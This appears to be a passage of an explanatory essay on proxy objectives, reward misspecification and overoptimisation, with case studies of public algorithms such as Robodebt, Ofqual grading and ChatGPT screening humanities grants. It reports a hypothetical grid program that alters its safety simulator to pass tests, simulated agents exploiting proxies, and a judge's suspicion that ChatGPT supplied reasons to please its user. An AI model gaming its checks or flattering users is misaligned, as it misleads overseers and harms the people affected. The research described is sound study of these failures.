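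No language model predicted the probabilities people attach to future events better than the no-change rule, which repeats each household's previous answer. In the main tasks of this type, more than a quarter of the real answers exactly matched the household's previous one, and the models predicted changes more often than they occurred.

Small groups are harder still to simulate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites industry tests in which accuracy fell as the group became narrower. Results also depend on the model. *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025) reports that proprietary models generally produce less disagreement among simulated respondents than open-source models do. A central bank could therefore change how divided the public appears by switching models.

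Better models may fix many of these errors. Simulations would still be most useful for preparing a survey, by finding confusing questions or suggesting which groups to interview. Even a perfect prediction of how people who may lose their jobs would answer does not give them a say in the decision.

### Recording reasons as well as choices

Reward models and exchange rates both start from choices between two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct the preferences behind these choices from their values, norms and reasons. A preference is therefore evidence of what someone values and can serve as a proxy for it, but should not be the target of alignment.

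The paper distinguishes preferring something as a good example of its kind from preferring it all things considered. One of the ten judges may think letter A is the better piece of writing and still believe the central bank should send letter B. If the form's only question is "Which letter is better?", the developers cannot tell which of these judgements they have collected.

Preferences also change, partly in response to the systems meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system aligned with what a person wants today may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. The system may even have created the wants it satisfies, as a chatbot trained to win approval could.

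*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick" models of value, which would contain more than a ranking or a score, and calls for aligning institutions as well as AI systems. In the letters example, a thin record would show only that a judge chose B. A thicker one might add that she thinks a public body owes people a warning before it puts their jobs at risk, and that she would hold to this even if the letter upset them. The bank could apply that reason to a press conference, which the judges never considered. The thicker record would also show if another judge had chosen B only because he found A patronising.

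A defender of preferences could reply that choices are easier to check than reasons, which people sometimes make up afterwards. Heylighen's argument supports this reply. If people are unaware of many of their own values, the reasons they give will leave those values out, while their choices may still reflect them. The best evidence would probably combine choices with stated reasons, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* does not reject every preference-based method.

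A richer record also gives more power to whoever interprets it. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that if people have preferences at several levels, it is unclear which level should have authority. An official who overrules what a woman says she wants, in the name of her deeper values, may be imposing his own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests defining an AI system's role in terms that people with different values could accept. For example, people who disagree about interest rates might still agree that a central bank's letter should mention job losses.

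Such agreement will not cover every case. Suppose one of the seven judges who preferred letter A thought a blunt warning could frighten businesses into cutting even more jobs. A thick record would do much more than a seven-to-three vote to explain why she disagreed with the judge who wanted a warning. But the bank has to send one letter. If the developers train a model on these records, a grader must still choose the better letter, and that choice becomes a score.

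## What optimisation does to a value left out of the target

A reward model's score, like a central bank's loss function, covers only some of the things people care about. Optimising the score may harm the values it leaves out, improve them or leave them unchanged. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the people who set the target will always end up worse off. These conditions are strict, and examining where they fail helps to identify values that a designer can safely omit.

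### Values that compete for the same resources

The model describes the world by a list of attributes that people would like more of. Utility, *U*, measures how well off people are overall and rises with every attribute. The attributes all depend on the same limited resources, so people cannot have as much as they like of everything, and each attribute has a minimum level. The designer gives a program a proxy for *U* that includes only some of the attributes. The program keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as the resources allow.

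Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that decides what to show its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all compete for users' attention and space on the screen. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers' proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

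Theorem 1 states that if the program settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its floor. Suppose diversity were still above its floor in that state. The program could then raise its score by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed attention to earn more revenue, so it would not yet have settled.

The argument doesn't depend on how much people value diversity. Optimisation pushes a value left out of the target to its floor even if people would give up almost anything to protect it. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad, because the floor may be tolerable.

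### Four attributes in numbers

In the website example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100:

*U* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, where *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the shared resource than the one before. Suppose revenue (*a*) and engagement (*b*) both start at 2, while diversity (*c*) and well-being (*d*) both start at 6.78. These values use the whole resource and give a utility of 17.6. The program then raises revenue and engagement equally, and lowers diversity and well-being equally to free the resource this requires.

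| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by only about 0.3 times as much, so the trade is good. At 5 the loss equals the gain, and at 7 it is seven times the gain. The program keeps trading diversity for revenue because its score does not count the lost diversity.

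Most of the fall in utility comes at the end. Between the sixth row and the last, utility falls by 3.4 while the proxy rises by 0.6, so someone who watched only the proxy would see slow, steady progress.

A system can push its target past the best point and still leave people better off than they would be without it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say a system does harm when it leaves people with less value than they would have had if nobody had deployed it. On the website that value is 17.6. When revenue and engagement reach 6, the program has passed the best point but the site is still better off than without it, and at 7 the program has done harm. Marklund and his co-authors call a result catastrophic only if it falls far below the value people would have had without the system. They judge how far by comparison with a world arranged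 with no regard to what people want, so a robot that knocks over a vase has done harm without causing a catastrophe.

### How far utility can fall

The website's loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Even a proxy that counted revenue alone would leave a utility of 10. Other values have no such floor. A family that runs out of savings, for example, can go into debt.

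Suppose the first unit of revenue lowers well-being by 1, and each further unit lowers it by twice as much as the one before. If well-being starts at 7 and cannot fall below zero, the program has to stop after three units of revenue. If well-being can keep falling, the program can go on to ten units, which would lower well-being by 1,023 in total.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition for losses of this kind. For every level of utility, the possible states of the world that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually run out of resources or drop below that level. If the condition holds, a program optimising any incomplete proxy will push people's utility down to any chosen level or below, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the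 converse, that if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this result.

The condition fails if trade-offs never get worse. If every unit of revenue reduced well-being by half a unit, a program that pursued revenue alone would raise utility for ever. But trade-offs usually get worse, because people care less about an extra unit of something they already have plenty of, and because each extra unit tends to take more resources to produce.

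The model's other assumption is harder to satisfy. The program must be able to trade any omitted attribute for one in the proxy, and a program that sets only an interest rate cannot. If it chooses between 0 and 8 percent in quarter-point steps, it has 33 options. The best-scoring option may leave pensioners' worry about prices far from its worst possible level. The assumption becomes more realistic as designers give a system more instruments. A program that also controlled bank lending rules, bond purchases and messages to the public would have many more ways to make such trades.

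### A pandemic policy that ignored politics

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when a policymaking program's target omits a political value. They used a COVID-19 simulation with a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day, an AI agent saw test results, but not the true number of infections, and decided whether to tighten, relax or keep restrictions, which had five stages. The researchers' full measure of success, the "true reward", covered public health, the economy and political cost, but they trained the agents on a proxy that left out political cost.

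The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes. The larger ones learned to tighten restrictions much earlier, which kept intensive care use low. Because the outbreak stayed small, the average level of restrictions was low too, so the larger networks scored better on the proxy. But they imposed strict rules while there was little sign of an epidemic in hospitals, which Pan and colleagues say could provoke public unrest. The true reward fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. When the researchers gave the networks better information by increasing random testing, the proxy stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

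In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later measured the loss in the same simulator. A baseline policy they built for comparison had a true reward of −12.26, where higher is better. Agents trained on the proxy alone, which left out political cost, had a median score of −29.57 over five training runs, about 17 points below the baseline. Agents trained on the true reward scored −2.65, nearly 10 points above the baseline.

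These numbers depend on how the researchers defined political cost. A real public might accept early restrictions if officials explained them well, and some people would say a government should accept unpopularity to save lives. The experiment does show that agents can work against an omitted value without being instructed to, because the most effective strategy conflicts with it.

Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed proxies in four simulations. Larger networks lowered the true reward with five of them. One of the other four, in the pandemic simulation, included health but gave it too little weight. The researchers chose these cases, so the count is not an estimate of how often omissions do harm in practice.

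Their results suggest that a weak system's good record is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability. If a health ministry tested a small model, found its advice acceptable and then bought a larger one, the larger model could recommend a different policy even with the same target.

### Overoptimised reward models

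The same rise and fall appears when developers train language models on scores. **Overoptimisation** means pursuing a proxy past the point where the thing it stands for gets worse. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

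One way to optimise is to have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. The researchers measured how far this moved the answers from the model's usual ones by a distance *d*, which grows slowly with *n*. The gold score then followed a simple curve:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors count later. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the gold score is highest when picking from about 150 answers, and picking from 24 million would give a result no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues found the curve using up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, gave a similar curve that falls more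 slowly.

Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus random noise of the same spread, and both followed a bell curve, an answer 4 points above average on the proxy would on average be 2 points above average in truth. Optimising would bring half the apparent gain, but it would never make things worse. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies must have had another kind of error, such as scoring some features of unusual answers too highly.

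Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the damage. A larger language model did not overoptimise more, which seems to conflict with the pandemic results. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and perhaps both found the same strategies, whereas the larger pandemic agents found one that the smaller agents had missed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's choices. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

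Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is a limit on how far the optimised answers may move from the original ones (the square of the distance *d*). The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling. A developer who goes from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*. She can then safely allow about twice as much movement, but the achievable gain rises by only about 41 percent.

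They tested the part of the formula that concerns data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a much larger gold model than Gao and colleagues had used. It fitted well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. They have not yet tested it with human judges.

More data would not necessarily correct for an omitted value, however. In these experiments, more comparisons brought the proxy closer to the whole target because the comparisons reflected everything the gold model scored. If every judge of the central bank's letter has a secure job and gives no thought to unemployment, a million more of their comparisons will not train a reward model to give weight to unemployment.

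### Very capable systems

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), considers systems capable enough to find the best way to satisfy a fixed target based only on outcomes. In its hypothetical example, a program runs the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for few outages and for passing regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

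A designer could forbid both tricks once somebody had noticed them. The difficulty, Marklund and colleagues argue, is that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They prove that, under their assumptions, a safe target must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1 outcome in 100 is safe, the program has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome, and the designers want a 90 percent chance of a safe result. The minimum is then

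1,000,000 × [0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99)] ≈ 5.5 million bits

That is less than a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The researchers reach their alarming conclusion because they expect safe outcomes to be far rarer than this. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for such a program might take terabytes, and that designers might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes.

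The main theorem also assumes that learning how people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value any other. But someone who objects to a blackout in March will also object to one in April. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that people value alike, arguing that the number of groups would still be huge. A huge number seems more plausible for a program that can rewrite its own software than for one that picks an interest rate. The researchers also note that most known examples of systems exploiting flaws in their targets have been harmless.

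### When leaving a value out does little harm

Leaving a value out of the target is harmless if nothing the program does affects that value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes don't change, and the proxy scores the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. One remedy they propose is to build systems that leave the omitted attributes unchanged. A program that decides which day the council collects each street's rubbish needs no term for the quality of the local library. But the designer has to check for indirect effects, because the new schedule could cost more and the council could pay for it by closing the library on Saturdays.

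Stopping early can also prevent harm. On the website, a program that stopped at any point before revenue and engagement reached 6.78 would leave people better off than they were at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation will do better than deploying nothing, however little information a target contains about what people want.

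A designer cannot use the law to work out where to stop, and the proxy keeps rising after utility has started to fall. Utility can also fall from the first step, as it would have if the website's proxy had counted diversity and well-being, which were already plentiful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee early gains only if the proxy covers the attributes that bring people the most benefit for the resources used, and if the program wastes nothing.

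Stopping early also gives up much of the benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to restrain their pandemic agents by penalising departures from the baseline policy. The best version reached a true reward of −10.24, closing about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and agents trained on the true reward. Penalising differences in the agents' actions, as developers usually do with language models, barely improved on the baseline. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which a designer who had left out a value could not do.

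An omitted value is also safe if it keeps improving along with the proxy. Pan and colleagues found an example in a video game where a plane earns points by shooting enemies and passing checkpoints. They rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger agents shot less but flew further, so they passed more checkpoints and scored higher. But some agents found a bug that let the plane hover at the start, where it survived without earning points.

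### Why past data cannot guarantee this

A designer might look for such a link in past data. If satisfaction with the economy has always been higher when inflation was steady, a program that steadies inflation would seem to raise satisfaction too.

In the website example, an analyst who had seen only the first three rows of the table would find that utility rose whenever the proxy did. That correlation is real, but it comes from a range in which the trade was still worth making, and the program then moves outside that range.

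Optimisation can also produce behaviour that past data hardly contain. Pan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues used the same traffic simulation, in which a program controlled some of the cars near a motorway junction. Its proxy was average speed, and the true goal included short journeys. With human drivers, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher, because traffic moves quickly when the road is clear. The program learned to stop its cars on the slip road so that they never joined the motorway. The many cars already on the motorway sped up, which raised the average, but the people on the slip road never reached their destinations. Human drivers almost never do this, so no record of their driving could have shown that average speed could rise while journeys got longer.

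Laidlaw and colleagues calculated how much a correlation can guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline policy, and let χ² (chi-squared) measure how much more often the new policy gets into situations that were rare under the old one. The true reward is certain to improve if the proxy improves by more than

√((1 − *r*²) χ²)

in units of the proxy's usual variation. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, an improvement of 0.44 is enough. If χ² rises to 100, the proxy has to improve by 4.4, although the correlation in the past data is exactly the same. If the program creates situations that never occurred before, the formula guarantees nothing.

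Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward after training may not reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues found that the two usually remained positively correlated even in agents that had done harm. Suppose an agent's true reward ranges from 10 to 20 across runs before training, and from 0 to 10 afterwards. The runs that score highest on the proxy may still have the highest true reward, but nearly all of the agent's runs are now worse than any before training.

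A central bank's records have the same limitation. They only show how people felt under interest rates that past committees were willing to set. If a program raised rates faster than any committee ever had, steady inflation and public satisfaction might no longer go together.

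## Public systems that left such values out

Proofs and simulations can show how leaving a value out of a target does harm. There are also real cases from public authorities, several of which ended in mass protest, in court or with the fall of a government. Some of these cases fit a common explanation, that somebody gave a computer the wrong goal. In others the computer was not pursuing a goal, and officials who were breaking the law used it to do simple arithmetic or answer a question.

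### A school timetable in Boston

In 2017, Boston's public schools wanted teenagers to start school later because research links more sleep to better test scores. Officials said younger children would then have to start earlier to keep transport costs down, according to *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017), by the local public broadcaster GBH. A team from MIT wrote a program to balance start times across the city and make bus routes more efficient.

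Boston's plan to change school start times gave 84 percent of the city's 125 schools a new start time (*5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*, 2017). It would have raised the share of older students starting at 8 a.m. or later from 27 percent to more than 94 percent.

The district also wanted the timetable to be fair. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, told parents that the old timetable favoured white children, according to GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). Under it, 10 percent of white children, 31 percent of Black children and 27 percent of Latino children started before 8 a.m. Under the new plan, just under half of the elementary school children in each group would start before 8.

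The plan would therefore have closed the gap by making early starts more common in every group. A measure that only compares the groups would show an improvement, even though more Black children would have had to start early than before. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour, as Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reported.

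Many families learned that their children would start school two hours earlier and therefore finish earlier. A father quoted in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* said that sending his daughter home at 2 o'clock would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. Other families would have had to pay for more after-school care.

The program's target either left out this disruption or gave it too little weight. Part of the disruption is easy to measure as the difference between each school's old and new start times. The designers could have limited each school's change to an hour. They could also have squared the changes, as central banks do with deviations from their inflation targets, which would have favoured many small changes over a few large ones. The harm done by an hour's change is much harder to measure, because a parent who works from home may hardly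 notice it, while a nurse on a fixed shift may have to give up her job.

About 10,000 students, family members and staff took part in the district's consultation, through 17 public meetings and other channels, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). But the organisers had not made clear how the changes would affect each child's day, and families could not try out the model. People could support later starts for teenagers without knowing that their own six-year-old would have to start earlier as a result.

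The School Committee approved the change unanimously in December 2017, and families saw the timetable that month. According to press reports collected by QUEST, a parents' campaign, hundreds of angry parents packed a committee meeting, where one said, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." The superintendent dropped the plan before the end of the month, writing that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

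The old timetable stayed in place after the plan was dropped, and the superintendent said it still contained "institutional inequities". The parents he had addressed earlier that month were mostly white. Their protest introduced a value that the plan had left out, but protests give most weight to people with the time and confidence to attend.

### Exam grades in England

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. Students still needed grades, especially for A-levels, which decide university places in England. Ministers said each student should receive the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exams, according to the exams regulator Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject.

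Teachers in one school may grade more generously than those in another, so Ofqual adjusted their estimated grades with a statistical model. Ofqual weighted a school's past results in a subject more heavily than its teachers' grades wherever that gave a better prediction.

In simplified form, the model gave students the grades that earlier classes at their school had received, in the order of their teachers' ranking. Suppose the best maths student at a school has received a B in each of the past three years. This year, the teachers rank Amina first and think she deserves an A, but the model gives her a B. She would have received an A for the same work if she had come first at a school whose best student always gets an A.

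Ofqual's model left out the value of judging students on their own work. It was meant to predict grades, and predictions can be accurate on average without respecting that value. If the model had been right about 95 students in 100, the other five could not have proved it wrong, because they had not sat an exam. A better model might have been wrong about only three, but those three would have had the same complaint.

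Emails published in Schools Week (*John Dickens*, 2021) include a warning that students would be judged "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit", and that the model would penalise schools that were improving. Ofqual had considered improvement but chose to leave it out because it thought that including trends would risk unfairness. It prioritised comparability with other years, and told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* that the adjustments would give the 2020 grades "the same currency".

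In Ofqual's consultation, 89 percent of respondents supported the model's aims. As in Boston, people had approved a general aim before they could see how it would affect them. Ofqual explained the model in a film and a factsheet, but held back its precise details until results day, when students also learned their grades.

The model had lowered many of the teachers' grades. Students protested, and the government withdrew the model within days. Each student then received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains.

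Giving each student the higher of the two grades also pushed results above what either method would have produced, which gave up the comparability with other years that the model was built to protect. If the teachers gave one student a B and another a C, and the model did the reverse, both students now got a B, although each method had given only one. Students who had taken their exams in 2019 and were competing for the same university places had not been given the higher of two grades.

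### Debts worked out from an average

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits by comparing their reported earnings with their tax records. It did not optimise or predict anything. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by an Australian financial regulator, says the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging".

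Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, but tax records give a total for the year. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and stops when income reaches A$1,000 a fortnight (these rules are invented). A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the second half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. The scheme therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$500 in 13 fortnights and owes A$6,500, when she actually owes nothing.

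The average is a proxy for what a person earned each fortnight. It is exact for someone with steady pay all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year often have irregular pay, so the proxy was least accurate for the group it was mainly used on.

The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Not everyone paid, but The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

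People found it hard to challenge a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt arose and sometimes gave no telephone number. Recipients had to send in payslips or bank statements, and some of the alleged overpayments dated back to 2010. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

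By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the government kept the scheme going. It did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that year. In 2020, the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

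The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

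Adding a term for the distress that debt letters cause would not have fixed the problem. With a large weight on distress, the scheme would have sent fewer letters, but many of the debts in them would still have been false. The law already constrained the scheme, but officials did not follow it.

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal had a similar cause. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made some families repay all the benefits they had received over small mistakes in their paperwork. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority used a computer model to help choose which parents to check. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but any parent who had made a small mistake would still have faced a ruinous bill.

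### A fraud detector designed to be fair

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a system it developed from 2021 to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public register of algorithms, lists three assessments, covering data protection, human rights and ethics.

In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) asked why the project failed despite this care. The city gave the journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. When tests showed that an early version was biased, the city revised it. The city then tried the revised version on live applications, but some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carries the investigation. The city concluded that the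 system was neither fair nor effective and scrapped it. The register gives the system's end date as September 2023.

A system can pass one test of fairness and fail another. Suppose Smart Check assessed 200 honest applicants, half of them born abroad, and wrongly flagged 10 people in each half. Its error rate would be the same for both groups, but all 20 people could be women. The designers could then equalize the error rates for men and women too, but the remaining errors might fall mostly on single parents or people with disabilities. They also have to choose which groups to compare and estimate the error rates from past applicants, who may not resemble future ones.

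In this case, the city included fairness in the design, found by experiment that it could not make the system fair, and stopped. Because the city had begun with a pilot, it learned this before it depended on the system.

Smart Check may still have left out whether the people affected accepted such a system at all. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* uses Smart Check to introduce a study of what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits systematically overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. A city that surveyed all its residents could therefore find broad support for a fraud detector that most of the people being checked do not want.

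### A chatbot that screened research grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work such as historical research, translations and museum projects. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled the cancellations unlawful, and its judgment details how officials had used ChatGPT.

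President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the President had created to cut spending, and had no experience of government, grants or the humanities.

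Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description, asked whether it related "at all to DEI", and told it to answer yes or no with a reason, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as DEI. It did the same for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". It also classified a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a similar project for veterans in West Texas.

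The judge, Colleen McMahon, suspected that ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them to please him. That is possible, but she had no experiment to test it. The wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers, since almost any work about people relates to diversity "at all" if nobody specifies how closely.

However, people made the most important choices. Before he used ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". When a lawyer later asked him about a documentary on a massacre of Black Americans in the 1870s, he agreed with ChatGPT that it was DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

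Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list, but he saw that some of them made no sense and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and kept only about 40 from the previous administration. DOGE staff then wrote the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them.

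The use of ChatGPT became public only because scholars and writers' groups sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned it. The judge ruled that this record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

The government argued that it was carrying out the President's policy and cutting unnecessary spending. The court accepted that a new administration may choose different priorities for future grants, but held that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government also blamed ChatGPT for any discrimination. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She ordered the government to withdraw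 the cancellation letters, though not to pay out the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

The obvious missing value is scholarly merit, which the question to ChatGPT did not mention. Congress had also told the agency to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities, but the screen counted such work as a reason to cancel. In terms of an objective function, the screen gave this value a negative weight rather than leaving it out.

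A clearer question would probably have prevented the cancellation of the books with flaps and the history of plastics, but the other cancellations would still have been unlawful.

### Comparing the causes

The table compares the six cases. Its last column has an assessment of whether the designers could have prevented the harm by adding the missing value to the system's target.

| Case | What the computer did | Main cause of the failure | Would adding the value have helped? |
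|---|---|---|---|
| Boston timetable | Searched for the best timetable | Disruption to families counted for little or nothing | Partly, but families still wanted different things |
| English exam grades | Predicted grades | The regulator chose comparability over individual merit | No, because the exams that would have shown merit had not taken place |
| Robodebt | Averaged incomes | A bad proxy and an unlawful rule, kept in place despite warnings | No |
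| Dutch childcare benefits | Helped choose whom to check | Harsh demands for repayment | No |
| Smart Check | Predicted which applications needed investigation | Bias that remained after testing and revision | The designers had already tried |
| US humanities grants | Answered a question about each grant | Officials acting without authority and for unlawful reasons | No |

Only the Boston program searched through a large number of options for the one with the best score. It also best fits the theory of omitted values, since it would choose an option that disrupted families more if that option scored better on what the program measured. Training a model like Smart Check also involves optimising, but only to fit past cases. The trained model scores applications without searching for ways to raise the score.

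In at least three of the cases, somebody had told the authorities about the problem. The English regulator had received warnings about individual merit, Australian tribunals had ruled against averaging, and McDonald had pointed to reasons on the list that made no sense. These authorities knew about the value and left it out because they decided that something else mattered more or did not want to hear about it, not because they lacked a way to represent it.

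The cause of a failure also determines who has to correct it. An engineer could have limited the changes to Boston's timetable with an afternoon's work, but to correct Robodebt, an engineer would first have had to persuade a minister or a senior official that the government was claiming money it was not owed.

### What people did in comparable cases

Whether a system made things worse depends partly on what people would have done without it, and they often did badly. In Boston, the timetable human planners had drawn up over the years sent Black children to school before 8 a.m. about three times as often as white children. The English regulator distrusted teachers' unadjusted grades because some schools would grade too harshly and others too generously, which would also have been unfair to their students.

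Human staff did not reliably correct the systems either. When Australians asked about their debts, they often reached temporary workers who did not know enough to help. Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, refused to review some debts until people provided their payslips or bank statements.

The humanities grants allow the most direct comparison, because the same agency had handled them both ways. In the past, outside experts, staff and an advisory council considered each application before the chairman decided. One senior official could remember only a couple of cancellations in about twenty years, all involving grantees who had broken the terms of their grants. Two people then took about three weeks to select more than a thousand grants for cancellation, using spreadsheets, keyword searches and ChatGPT.

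But the comparison does not isolate the chatbot's effect, because DOGE also changed the people, the purpose and the timetable. Fox's keyword search shows that he could have produced a similar list without AI. The old procedure was slow because people considered each grant. ChatGPT gave Fox a separate written reason for every grant, which made his list look as though someone had done the same.

Scale is a more general difference. A careless official can raise false debts only in the cases she handles, while the averaging rule made the same error for hundreds of thousands of people. This uniformity also makes the errors easier to stop, because a court that has examined the rule can end them all at once. If a thousand officials had each misjudged cases in their own way, their victims would have had to challenge those errors separately.

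### What a collection of scandals cannot show

These cases do not show how often omitting a value does harm. Suppose journalists have reported ten scandals in a country, each involving a public system that left out something important. If 100 of the country's systems have such gaps, one in ten has ended in scandal, but if 10,000 do, the rate is one in a thousand. The reports do not show how many systems have such gaps.

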